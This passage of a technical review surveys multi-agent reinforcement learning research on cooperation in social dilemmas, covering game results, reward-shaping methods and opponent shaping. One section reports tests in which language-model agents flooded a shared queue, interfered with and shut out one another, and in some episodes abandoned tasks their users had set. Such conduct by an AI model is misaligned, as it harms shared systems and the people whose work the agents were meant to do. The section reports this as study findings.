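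More patient agents, meaning those that discounted the future less, defected more in both games. Patience can help sustain cooperation when agents can punish defection later, but these agents acted only on what they could currently see, so they could not respond to past defection. In Gathering, patience probably made attacking more attractive, because an attack pays off only later, when the rival is gone. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents stayed peaceful.

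Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone, so the extra capacity helped with the harder skill in both games. A payoff table would not show this difference, since both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma.

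### Harvest and Cleanup

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied larger groups in an early version of Harvest, the game in which apples grow back faster near other apples. At each step, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 10% if more than four apples are nearby, 5% if three or four are, 1% if one or two are, and 0 if none are. Players can fire a beam that removes any player it hits for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for either player.

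On a small map, a single deep Q-learner came close to the best sustainable policy. Twelve independent learners on a larger map went through three phases:

- For about 900 episodes, they wandered and picked whatever they found. Apples stayed plentiful, and the agents learned not to bother with the beam.
- They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
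- From about episode 1,500, they learned to shoot rivals to protect scarce apples. With some agents always out of the game, the apples had time to recover, and the total harvest slightly passed its original level.

The group never learned to restrain itself the way the single agent had. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable.

Whether an agent gains by leaving an apple depends on group size and discounting. Suppose the agent gives up 1 point now, and this produces three extra apples 100 steps later, which N agents share equally. With discount factor γ, the agent's net gain is 3γ¹⁰⁰/N − 1. When γ = 0.99, a single agent gains about 0.10, but each agent would lose 0.45 in a group of two and 0.91 in a group of twelve. When γ = 0.999, an agent in a group of two also gains, but one in a group of three still loses. A higher discount factor therefore favours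 cooperation here, whereas in Gathering it favoured attack.

An agent's return does not show whether its group is fighting or running out of apples. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures: efficiency (the total reward per step), sustainability (the average time at which rewards arrive), peace (the average number of agents still in the game) and equality, defined as

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ),

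where Rᵢ is agent i's return. If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, E is 0.75. In a 1,000-step episode, a steady harvest has a sustainability of about 500, while a steady harvest that ends halfway through has about 250.

The group's recovery involved conflict and sometimes produced inequality. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably, while the rest depleted most of the remaining map. In another, all twelve could use the beam, and walls divided the map into regions. Inequality was higher when each region had a single entrance, because the first agent that learned to guard a region could keep most of the apples there. That agent's lead eventually faded when the regions were equally rich, but lasted when one region was richer.

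By late in training on the open map, an agent earned more reward by using the beam, whatever the other agents did, so the equilibrium was for all twelve to use it. The group's total reward would have been highest if only five had used it.

Hughes and colleagues later tested groups of five in Harvest and Cleanup. Their beam fined its target 50 points and took 1 point from the user, but did not remove anyone. Ordinary actor-critic learners failed to find a good outcome for the group in either game. Fines can deter over-harvesting, but unlike removals, they do not automatically reduce the number of harvesters. The two studies also used different algorithms and regrowth rates, so the beam may not be the only reason for the different results.

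Cooperation is particularly hard to start in Cleanup. The river begins with too much waste for any apples to grow, so nobody earns a point until someone cleans. The others can then pick the new apples first, so a learner that tries cleaning is likely to get little reward.

### Results with current algorithms

These experiments used the algorithms of 2016 to 2018. For *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine environments to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of the simplest one take under 3 hours, compared with around 150 hours or more in the earlier software. They trained independent agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The table compares the mean returns of agents that each maximised their own reward with those of agents that shared one reward.

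| Environment | The temptation | Own reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Take the other player's coins: +1 for the taker, −2 for the other | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | Pick the last apples in a patch | 67 | 420 |
| Cleanup | Leave the cleaning to others | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Mine iron alone for 1 point instead of gold together for 8 each | 446 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | Eat mushrooms that reward only the eater | 232 | 398 |
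| Gift Refinement | Keep tokens that would triple if given away | 105 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collect "defect" tokens before meeting others | 144 | 227 |

Faster simulators and a newer algorithm have not removed the problem. Self-interested agents still earned nothing in Cleanup. In two other versions of Harvest, where walls enclose some of the apples, they got about a fifth of the return of agents trained on a shared reward.

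How much return self-interested learners lose depends on the game. In Coop Mining, two to four agents must mine the same gold within three steps, and each then gets 8 points. Cooperation rewards every participant immediately, and the self-interested agents reached 61% of the return achieved with a shared reward. In Cleanup, the benefit of cooperating comes later and goes mostly to others.

Agents can achieve more when they keep part of their individual incentive than when they fully share the reward. In Cleanup, agents with this mix reached 1,780. They probably did better because a fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped.

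### How agents do with strangers

A high total return during training doesn't show how agents will treat an unfamiliar partner, or how the partner will treat them. The next table lists total returns over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Policy | With a copy of itself | Against a constant defector | What the defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 0 | 500 |
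| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 99 | 104 |
| Always defect | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first two policies look the same in self-play, but a defector can take everything from one and almost nothing extra from the other. Guo and colleagues found a similar weakness in Harvest: Open when they mixed agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on their individual rewards. The cooperators had learned to leave apples in each patch. A single defector could take the last apples and stop the patch from regrowing, which severely reduced everyone else's returns.

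Melting Pot, a set of games and tests from DeepMind, measures how trained agents do with strangers. The first version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 test scenarios. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 games. Most of the games involve mixed interests, and they include Cleanup, Harvest and Coins. A test has three steps:

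1. Researchers train a group of agents, called the focal population, in one of the games. They may use any method and as much training as they like.
2. The test places some of these agents in the same game with a background population, whose members they have never met. Nobody retrains the focal agents for the test.
3. The score is the average return of the focal agents. It leaves out the background agents' returns.

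In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, so the test can show whether a few strangers disrupt their cooperation. In Cleanup, for instance, a tester could add two agents that never clean. In visitor mode, focal agents are the minority and may need to work out the group's conventions.

Agapiou and colleagues chose the focal agents' average return because the total return of all players would always be zero in a zero-sum game. However, agents can score well on this measure by exploiting the background population. The researchers suggest also measuring the background agents' average return and how equally returns are spread among them, as a sign of how the trained agents might affect people.

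In 2023, a contest used Melting Pot to compare agents from outside teams. More than 100 teams took part, and several entries beat the established baselines. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that the contest scaled each average return so that the worst baseline scored 0 and the best scored 1. If the worst baseline earned 20 points per agent and the best earned 100, an entry that earned 60 would score 0.5. An entry that scored above 1 therefore beat the best baseline, but it could still be far from full cooperation if all the baselines did badly in that game.

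The same analysis estimated how much each scenario depended on cooperative abilities. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not require these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating. The winner reportedly used hand-written rules tailored to the contest's games. Testing agents with unfamiliar partners makes it harder for them to succeed just by fitting their training partners, but they can still earn a high average score from scenarios that require little cooperation.

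### Language models placed in dilemmas

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests of agents built from the company's Claude language models. Anthropic did not train the agents on the games they played. Their behaviour came from their general training and instructions, so the tests do not show what the agents would learn from repeated rewards.

In one test, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the queue by checking it automatically up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. As in a commons dilemma, each agent had a reason to make requests more often, and the agents were so similar that they all responded the same way.

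Agents that could talk to each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic does not give the payoffs or the number of rounds, so the result is hard to interpret. If the agents knew which round was last, standard theory would predict defection in that round.

Such similarity can help in a stag hunt, but not when agents need to take turns or choose different roles. Anthropic also observed it outside the games, in an early test of joint programming where 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. Anthropic expects less uniform behaviour in real use, where agents will have different histories and come from different developers.

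A third test gave agents incompatible tasks. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with each other's work.

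The outcomes of the conflicts differed widely by model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, meaning all three agents agreed on a way to stop. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one agent shutting the others out or with no settlement. Agents that reached a truce often recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile, undid the damage, and asked a person to decide.

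However, the newer Mythos-class agents often shut the others out before agreeing to a truce, so the final outcome doesn't show all of the conflict. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language made the software run fastest. The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them.

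## Can a change of rewards make agents cooperate?

A designer who wants agents to cooperate can leave the game as it is and change the reward each agent learns from. The simplest change is to have each agent maximise

(1 − w) × its own reward + w × its co-player's reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects against a cooperator now gets 5(1 − w), and one that cooperates with a defector gets 5w. If both players do the same thing, their payoffs are equal, so w makes no difference.

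| Outcome for the agent | w = 0 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It defects against a cooperator | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| It cooperates with a defector | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating is the better response to a defector when 5w > 1, or w > 0.2, and to a cooperator when 3 > 5(1 − w), or w > 0.4. Above 0.4, cooperating is the best response to either action. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the best response is to do the opposite of the co-player, as in chicken, so one player may still exploit the other. Below 0.2, both players still defect. In the earlier versions of chicken and the stag hunt, any weight above 1/3 makes cooperating the best response to either action.

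An agent's social value orientation is the weight it puts on others' rewards relative to its own, here w/(1 − w). Psychologists express it as an angle whose tangent is this ratio. A selfish agent has an angle of 0°, one that weighs both rewards equally has 45°, and a pure altruist has 90°. The threshold of w = 0.4 corresponds to about 34°.

Mixing rewards is less reliable in larger groups. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents on each agent's own reward plus a multiple of the other agents' rewards. The best multiple, 0.85, raised the group's total in both Cleanup and Harvest. But in every Cleanup solution that scored more than 20 points, at least one agent earned nothing.

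### Penalties for inequality

Inequity aversion makes the distribution of rewards matter. Hughes and colleagues adapted it from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its ordinary reward, eᵢ is a running total of its recent rewards, and the sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term penalises it for earning more, which they compare to guilt.

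In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, guilt with weight β cuts the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 5 − 5β, so cooperation becomes a best response to cooperation once β reaches 0.4. Envy makes being exploited even worse, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium and the game becomes a stag hunt.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group's return rose. Envy did not help there, because fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent made the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra penalties, so inequity aversion seems to work partly by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

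### Groups with different orientations

Early work usually gave every agent the same preferences. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, compared uniform populations with mixed ones. Each population had 30 agents, and a random five played in each episode. Agent i learned from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − k |θ_target − θ|, with θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward).

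For example, an agent with 30 recent points whose co-players average 10 has an angle of about 18°. If its target is 45°, it receives a penalty for the 27° gap. The table shows the average total return and equality, where 1 means all agents earn the same. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest with the apples in separate patches.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total | equality | Cleanup: total | equality |
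|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Pure altruists earned a lot in total, but most of them worked for the others while a few collected nearly all the apples. The mixed populations with an average target of 75° shared rewards much more equally. Within them, agents with higher targets cleaned more, went to clean while there were still apples to pick, and were less likely to take the last apple in a patch.

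It is less clear that variety itself caused the improvement. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the mixed group's gain over the 90° group may come partly from its lower average angle. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and mixed populations, mixing made little difference.

### Rewards for influence

Inequity aversion and McKee and colleagues' method both require agents to see each other's rewards. Jaques and colleagues instead reward an agent for affecting what others do. Agent k's bonus is

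c_k = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | a_k, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The first distribution is what co-player j would do given k's actual action, and the second averages over the actions k could have taken. Suppose j turns right with probability 0.9 after k's move, but with probability 0.5 on average. The bonus is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If k's action made no difference to j, the bonus would be zero.

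In one Cleanup run, the agent with this bonus learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so a co-player could infer from its movements that there were apples out of sight. The next table compares the group's total reward under three versions of the method with earlier results.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
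| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by predicting others' actions | 392 | 588 |

No version beat inequity aversion in both games. Only the last version lets agents train independently, because the first two need access to co-players' policies during training. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in ways that don't help them, such as by blocking their path.

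### Payments between agents

Agents can also pay each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player promises the other 2.1 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets only 5 − 2.1 = 2.9, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 2.1, compared with 1 for defecting. Both therefore do best to cooperate. But if only one player can pay, the deal may be unfair. That player can defect and offer the other just over 1 to cooperate, which leaves the payer with almost 4 and the cooperator with just over 1.

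In Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents (LIO), a 2020 method by Jiachen Yang and colleagues, agents learn how much to reward each other. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a second function that sets the rewards it gives according to what others do. The agent adjusts these rewards by estimating how they will change the recipients' next learning update and how that will affect its own return. In a small version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean and the other learned to reward it for cleaning.

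Such payments may stop working if the scale of rewards changes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperating the best choice. If all payoffs become ten times larger, the dilemma is the same, but the token must be worth at least 10.

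Their own method, DRIVE, replaces fixed payments with reward differences:

1. An agent whose latest reward is at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the reported figure from its own average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its own reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

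Suppose a defector reports a reward of 5 to a player who has been averaging 0. The difference is −5, so the defector's reward falls to 0 and the other player's rises to 5. Two steady cooperators both earn 3, so their rewards stay the same. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the adjustments by ten.

Altmann and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. During training, they raised rewards to five times their original size, shrank them to under 2%, increased them in steps, or made them rise and fall. DRIVE kept agents cooperating, apart from brief dips when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero. LIO handled every change only in four-agent Coins, and MATE lost cooperation almost everywhere. With constant rewards, MATE did about as well as DRIVE, so DRIVE's main advantage is that it needs no retuning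 when rewards change.

Inequity aversion also failed in their prisoner's dilemma, but they used β = 0.05, the value that had worked best for Hughes and colleagues. With their payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, cooperation in a single round requires a β of at least 1/3. The result shows that settings from one game may not transfer to another, and inequity aversion might still work in this game with a larger β.

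### Contracts and taxes

With a binding contract, agents choose whether to change their rewards. In a 2023 method by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, one agent proposes a rule for transferring rewards and the others accept or refuse. If they accept, the transfers happen automatically. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule could require a player who defects against a cooperator to transfer 3 to the cooperator. The defector then gets 2 and the cooperator 3, so cooperating is best whatever the other player does. A selfish player has a reason to sign, because signing leads to a payoff of 3 and refusing leads to 1. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents observe the full state and have a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes total welfare.

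In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in 2020, a separate planner can change the workers' rewards through taxes. Workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses to earn coins. A worker's reward rises with its coins and falls with its effort. The planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each tax period, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner's reward is total income multiplied by a measure of equality.

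The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement. High taxes on top incomes may make skilled workers build less, and the planner learns this only as the workers adapt. Each new tax schedule also changes the workers' environment, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore first trained the workers without taxes, then phased taxes in.

The learned taxes produced a 16% higher product of income and equality than a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Workers learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. In a test with human participants, the learned taxes did about as well as Saez's formula on the same measure. The planner must have the power to tax workers, but the workers don't have to care about each other.

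### Learning when to punish

Punishment can deter defection, but it also leaves the punisher worse off, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, found that ordinary learners given a punishing action did not learn to use it effectively. Other earlier methods give agents a bonus reward for punishing, but with one of these, they found that both agents in Coins ended up punishing everything and never learned to collect coins.

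In Tang and colleagues' method, each agent first trains a network to identify which of a co-player's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. It treats an action as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than a random choice would. More harmful actions bring larger fines, and the agent punishes less often if earlier fines did not reduce defection. Its total reward is

rᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ c − Σⱼ wⱼᵢ δ,

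where wᵢⱼ is how severely agent i punishes agent j, c is the cost of a full punishment to the punisher and δ is the fine.

In one game, five players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pool, which is tripled and split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 from their own unit, a loss of 0.4. If the other four players each fine a non-contributor δ, contributing gives a higher payoff when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In experiments, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 worked only when the punishment cost was 0.4 or less.

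The method also did better than existing methods in four grid games. Replacing the trained network with a random one cut the total reward in Coins from 24.6 to 0.01. Always punishing defection, instead of adjusting how often to punish it, made almost no difference when all agents used the method. The adjustment matters against opponents that never respond to fines, because the punisher gives up less reward punishing them. The totals are rewards from the game itself, before subtracting fines and the reward agents give up to punish others.

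However, a built-in rule determines whether agents punish, and they learn only how to act in the game. In Tang and colleagues' analysis, an agent loses the same amount of reward by punishing whether or not it contributes, so this loss doesn't affect what it learns. A selfish agent that could switch the rule off would keep that reward and still benefit from other agents' punishments.

### Unequal roles and relationships

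Most of these methods assume that agents who behave equally well will earn equal amounts. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) show how this assumption can mislead, using a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner's earlier conviction adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator gets three, so the defector looks like the victim if we compare only their sentences.

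Demir and colleagues tested a version of Harvest in which five agents got 1.5 points per apple and five got 0.5. Inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving. With McKee and colleagues' method, the low earners fired at high earners in particular, since removing them narrowed the gap.

Their solution has three parts. Agents compare rewards after scaling each agent's running total to its own range,

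êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far).

A designer can also give a stronger social preference to agents whose actions affect others more. Finally, agents share their figures only with those they can see, and pass on what they have heard about the rest. With these changes, low earners no longer singled out high earners, and agents learned to cooperate faster in Coins. However, the scaling could hide how badly an agent is doing if others have always exploited it, because its maximum would be low.

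An agent may also learn from the rewards of some co-players and not others. In Gao and Ventresca (2026), *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, each agent learned from its own reward plus the rewards of certain neighbours in a social network. In one network, a central agent was linked to four others that had no links to each other, and it learned from the rewards of all four as well as its own. In Cleanup, the central agent became a full-time cleaner in all five training runs and earned the least.

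Gao and Ventresca also tried making agents care only about neighbours with whom they formed a triangle. The agents in these triangles divided cleaning and harvesting among themselves. Agents outside the triangles never cleaned, and exploited this cooperation by taking apples that the others' work had made possible.

### Maximising the total or the product

Adding up rewards treats an extra apple as equally valuable whoever gets it. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use logarithms instead. Agent i maximises

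log Vᵢ + α Σ log Vⱼ,

where V is an agent's expected return and the sum runs over the other agents. An extra apple then counts ten times as much for an agent with a return of 2 as for one with a return of 20. At α = 1, the agents together maximise the product of their returns.

Returns must be positive, so suppose the designer adds 1 to each payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, changing 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 4, 2 and 1. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at α = log(6/4)/log(4/1) ≈ 0.29, and mutual defection remains one until α = log(2/1)/log(6/2) ≈ 0.63. Between these values the game is a stag hunt, whereas simple reward mixing produced chicken. The thresholds depend on the constant added. Adding 10 instead of 1 raises the first threshold to about 0.55, even though the players' incentives before the change of rewards are the same in both cases.

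With seven agents in Cleanup, maximising the product led to about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for maximising the sum. Under the sum, only two agents learned to harvest. Perfectly trained agents that maximise the sum could not do worse on total reward, so the gap must come from difficulties in learning. Training was also short, at 300,000 steps. Among the weights tested with one of the two algorithms, α = 0.7 worked best and α = 1 worst. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that agents can do better if they keep part of their individual incentive.

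### Who would accept the new rewards?

Suppose the owners of two agents choose their weights before the agents play the prisoner's dilemma. If both choose w = 0.5, the agents cooperate and each owner gets 3. If only one does, that owner's agent cooperates while the other defects, so that owner gets 0 and the other gets 5. If both choose w = 0, the agents defect and each owner gets 1. The owners therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma when they choose the weights.

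This is not a problem for a designer who controls every agent, such as a company running a fleet of warehouse robots. The company can choose the weights by testing several values, as Hughes and colleagues and McKee and colleagues did, and no agent can opt out. It could also train all the robots on the total reward, but then it is hard to tell whose actions helped. Hughes and colleagues also warn that agents trained this way may depend too much on the particular partners they trained with.

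A designer who controls only one agent has to consider how other agents will treat it. Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents were easy to exploit, and in Cleanup the whole group had to be guilty for cooperation to work. In Harvest, a single envious agent could protect the apples, because its fines reduced other agents' rewards whether or not those rewards included a fairness term. DRIVE lacks this protection because each agent applies the adjustment to its own learning. An agent that ignores the protocol keeps the full gain from defecting, and one that sends false reports can impose penalties on cooperators. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on truthful communication.

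Fines can reach newcomers, but agents lose reward when fines are imposed. In Harvest, each successful fine lowers the group's total reward by the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues report that huge amounts of reward were lost this way. A planner with authority over all the agents could fund enforcement through taxes. A contract avoids most of the loss if the threat of a transfer is enough to deter defection, and a transfer moves reward between agents without destroying it. But someone must be able to enforce the contract, and as Demir and colleagues point out, deciding which behaviour counts as defection often requires a central judge.

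## Can an agent influence how others learn?

An agent can also encourage cooperation without changing rewards, by considering that its co-players are learning. If they will learn to cooperate with an agent that reciprocates, even a selfish agent has a reason to reciprocate. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although the "opponent" may be a partner. A naive learner is an independent learner that follows the gradient of its own return.

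### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected return when the two policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner tries to increase V₁ at the current θ₂. A LOLA agent tries to increase the return it will get after agent 2's next update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, so

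Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. For a small step,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁.

Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives agent 1's update, with step size δ:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

- δ ∇₁V₁ is the step a naive learner would take.
- ∇₂V₁ shows which changes in agent 2's policy would help agent 1.
- ∇₁∇₂V₂ shows how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

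The last term of the update therefore moves agent 1 towards policies that make agent 2 learn something useful to agent 1. (The full derivative has another term, which Foerster and colleagues drop because they want the agent to influence agent 2's update, not adapt to it.)

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the shaping term pushes agent 1 further towards defection. If agent 1 cooperates with probability x, agent 2 gains 1 + x by defecting, so more cooperation from agent 1 increases agent 2's incentive to defect.

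The result changes when agent 1 can respond to what agent 2 did. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round. Agent 1 copies agent 2's last action with probability k and otherwise defects, so k = 0 means always defecting and k = 1 is tit-for-tat. Agent 1 then cooperates with probability ky, and the average payoffs per round are

V₁ = 1 + 4y − ky − ky² and V₂ = 1 − y + 4ky − ky².

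At k = y = 0.5, the three parts of the update are:

- ∂V₁/∂k = −(y + y²) = −0.75. Copying costs agent 1 something now, so a naive learner would lower k.
- ∂V₁/∂y = 4 − k − 2ky = 3. Agent 1 gains if agent 2 cooperates more.
- ∂²V₂/∂k∂y = 4 − 2y = 3. The more agent 1 copies, the more agent 2 gains by cooperating.

LOLA's slope for k is −0.75 + 9η, which is positive if η is above 1/12. If agent 2 learns fast enough, agent 1 moves towards tit-for-tat out of self-interest.

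Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled play, LOLA's average fell to −1.17.

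A separate set of runs tested whether an agent would choose LOLA over other learning rules. The next table gives both agents' average rewards. Second-order LOLA assumes that the co-player uses LOLA.

| Agent 1's rule | Agent 2 naive | Agent 2 LOLA | Agent 2 second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

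LOLA earns more than naive learning against all three rules, and second-order LOLA does worse than LOLA against both rules tested. This suggests that there is no arms race towards deeper reasoning among these three rules, but Foerster and colleagues did not test co-players that search more widely for ways to exploit LOLA.

LOLA needs a lot of information and computation. Two policies with 1,000 parameters each have a million mixed second derivatives, and estimates of them from sampled play are noisy. The agent also needs the co-player's parameters or a model fitted to the co-player's actions. In Coins (also called Coin Game), LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters and about 60% of the time when they used fitted models. LOLA also looks only one update ahead, so it misses benefits that take more updates to appear.

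When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant" and notes that LOLA can push agents away from stable outcomes that ordinary gradient learning would preserve. COLA instead trains a neural network to represent both agents' updates, so that each takes the other's actual update into account.

### Treating each episode as one step

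Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids LOLA's derivatives and looks further ahead. It treats learning as a larger game in which each step is a whole episode of the original game. The state of the larger game is everyone's current policy. The shaper's action is to choose its own policy for the next episode, and its reward is its return in that episode. The co-players' learning is part of this larger game's environment, so the shaper can use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its total return over many episodes.

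For example, suppose a co-player in the prisoner's dilemma starts by cooperating half the time and learns its best response after one episode. A shaper that always defects averages 3 per round in the first episode and 1 in each later one, because the co-player learns to defect. Over ten episodes, these averages add up to 12. A shaper that plays tit-for-tat averages only 2.25 per round in the first episode, but the co-player then learns to cooperate, so the shaper gets 3 per round in each later episode and its averages add up to 29.25.

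M-FOS uses one network to play and another to choose how the first should play. SHAPER, introduced by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, does both jobs with a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. The network can respond to the last move and to changes in the co-player since earlier episodes. Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies, which try many random changes to the network and move towards the ones that work best.

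Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found a problem with how earlier methods assign credit. Learners usually play a batch of B games at once and update their policy from all of them. An action in one game therefore has only a small effect on the co-player's update, but that update then affects all B games. Their method, COALA-PG, weights each action by

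(1/B) × [ later rewards in this game during this episode + rewards in all B games during later episodes ].

Suppose B is 16. A defection gains the shaper 2 points in the game where it happens but makes the co-player slightly less cooperative, which later loses the shaper 0.25 points in each of the 16 games. The total effect is 2 − 16 × 0.25 = −2. A method that counted only the game with the defection would calculate 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 and learn to defect. According to Meulemans and colleagues, M-FOS also gives the current episode too much weight.

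In a prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents trained in a group that included naive learners cooperated with each other, while the same network trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting. COALA-PG brought similar gains in a two-player version of Cleanup, where its agents shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less. Lee and colleagues, whose own method comes later in this section, rebuilt COALA-PG without any released code to work from. They reproduced its exploitation of naive learners but not the cooperation in mixed groups.

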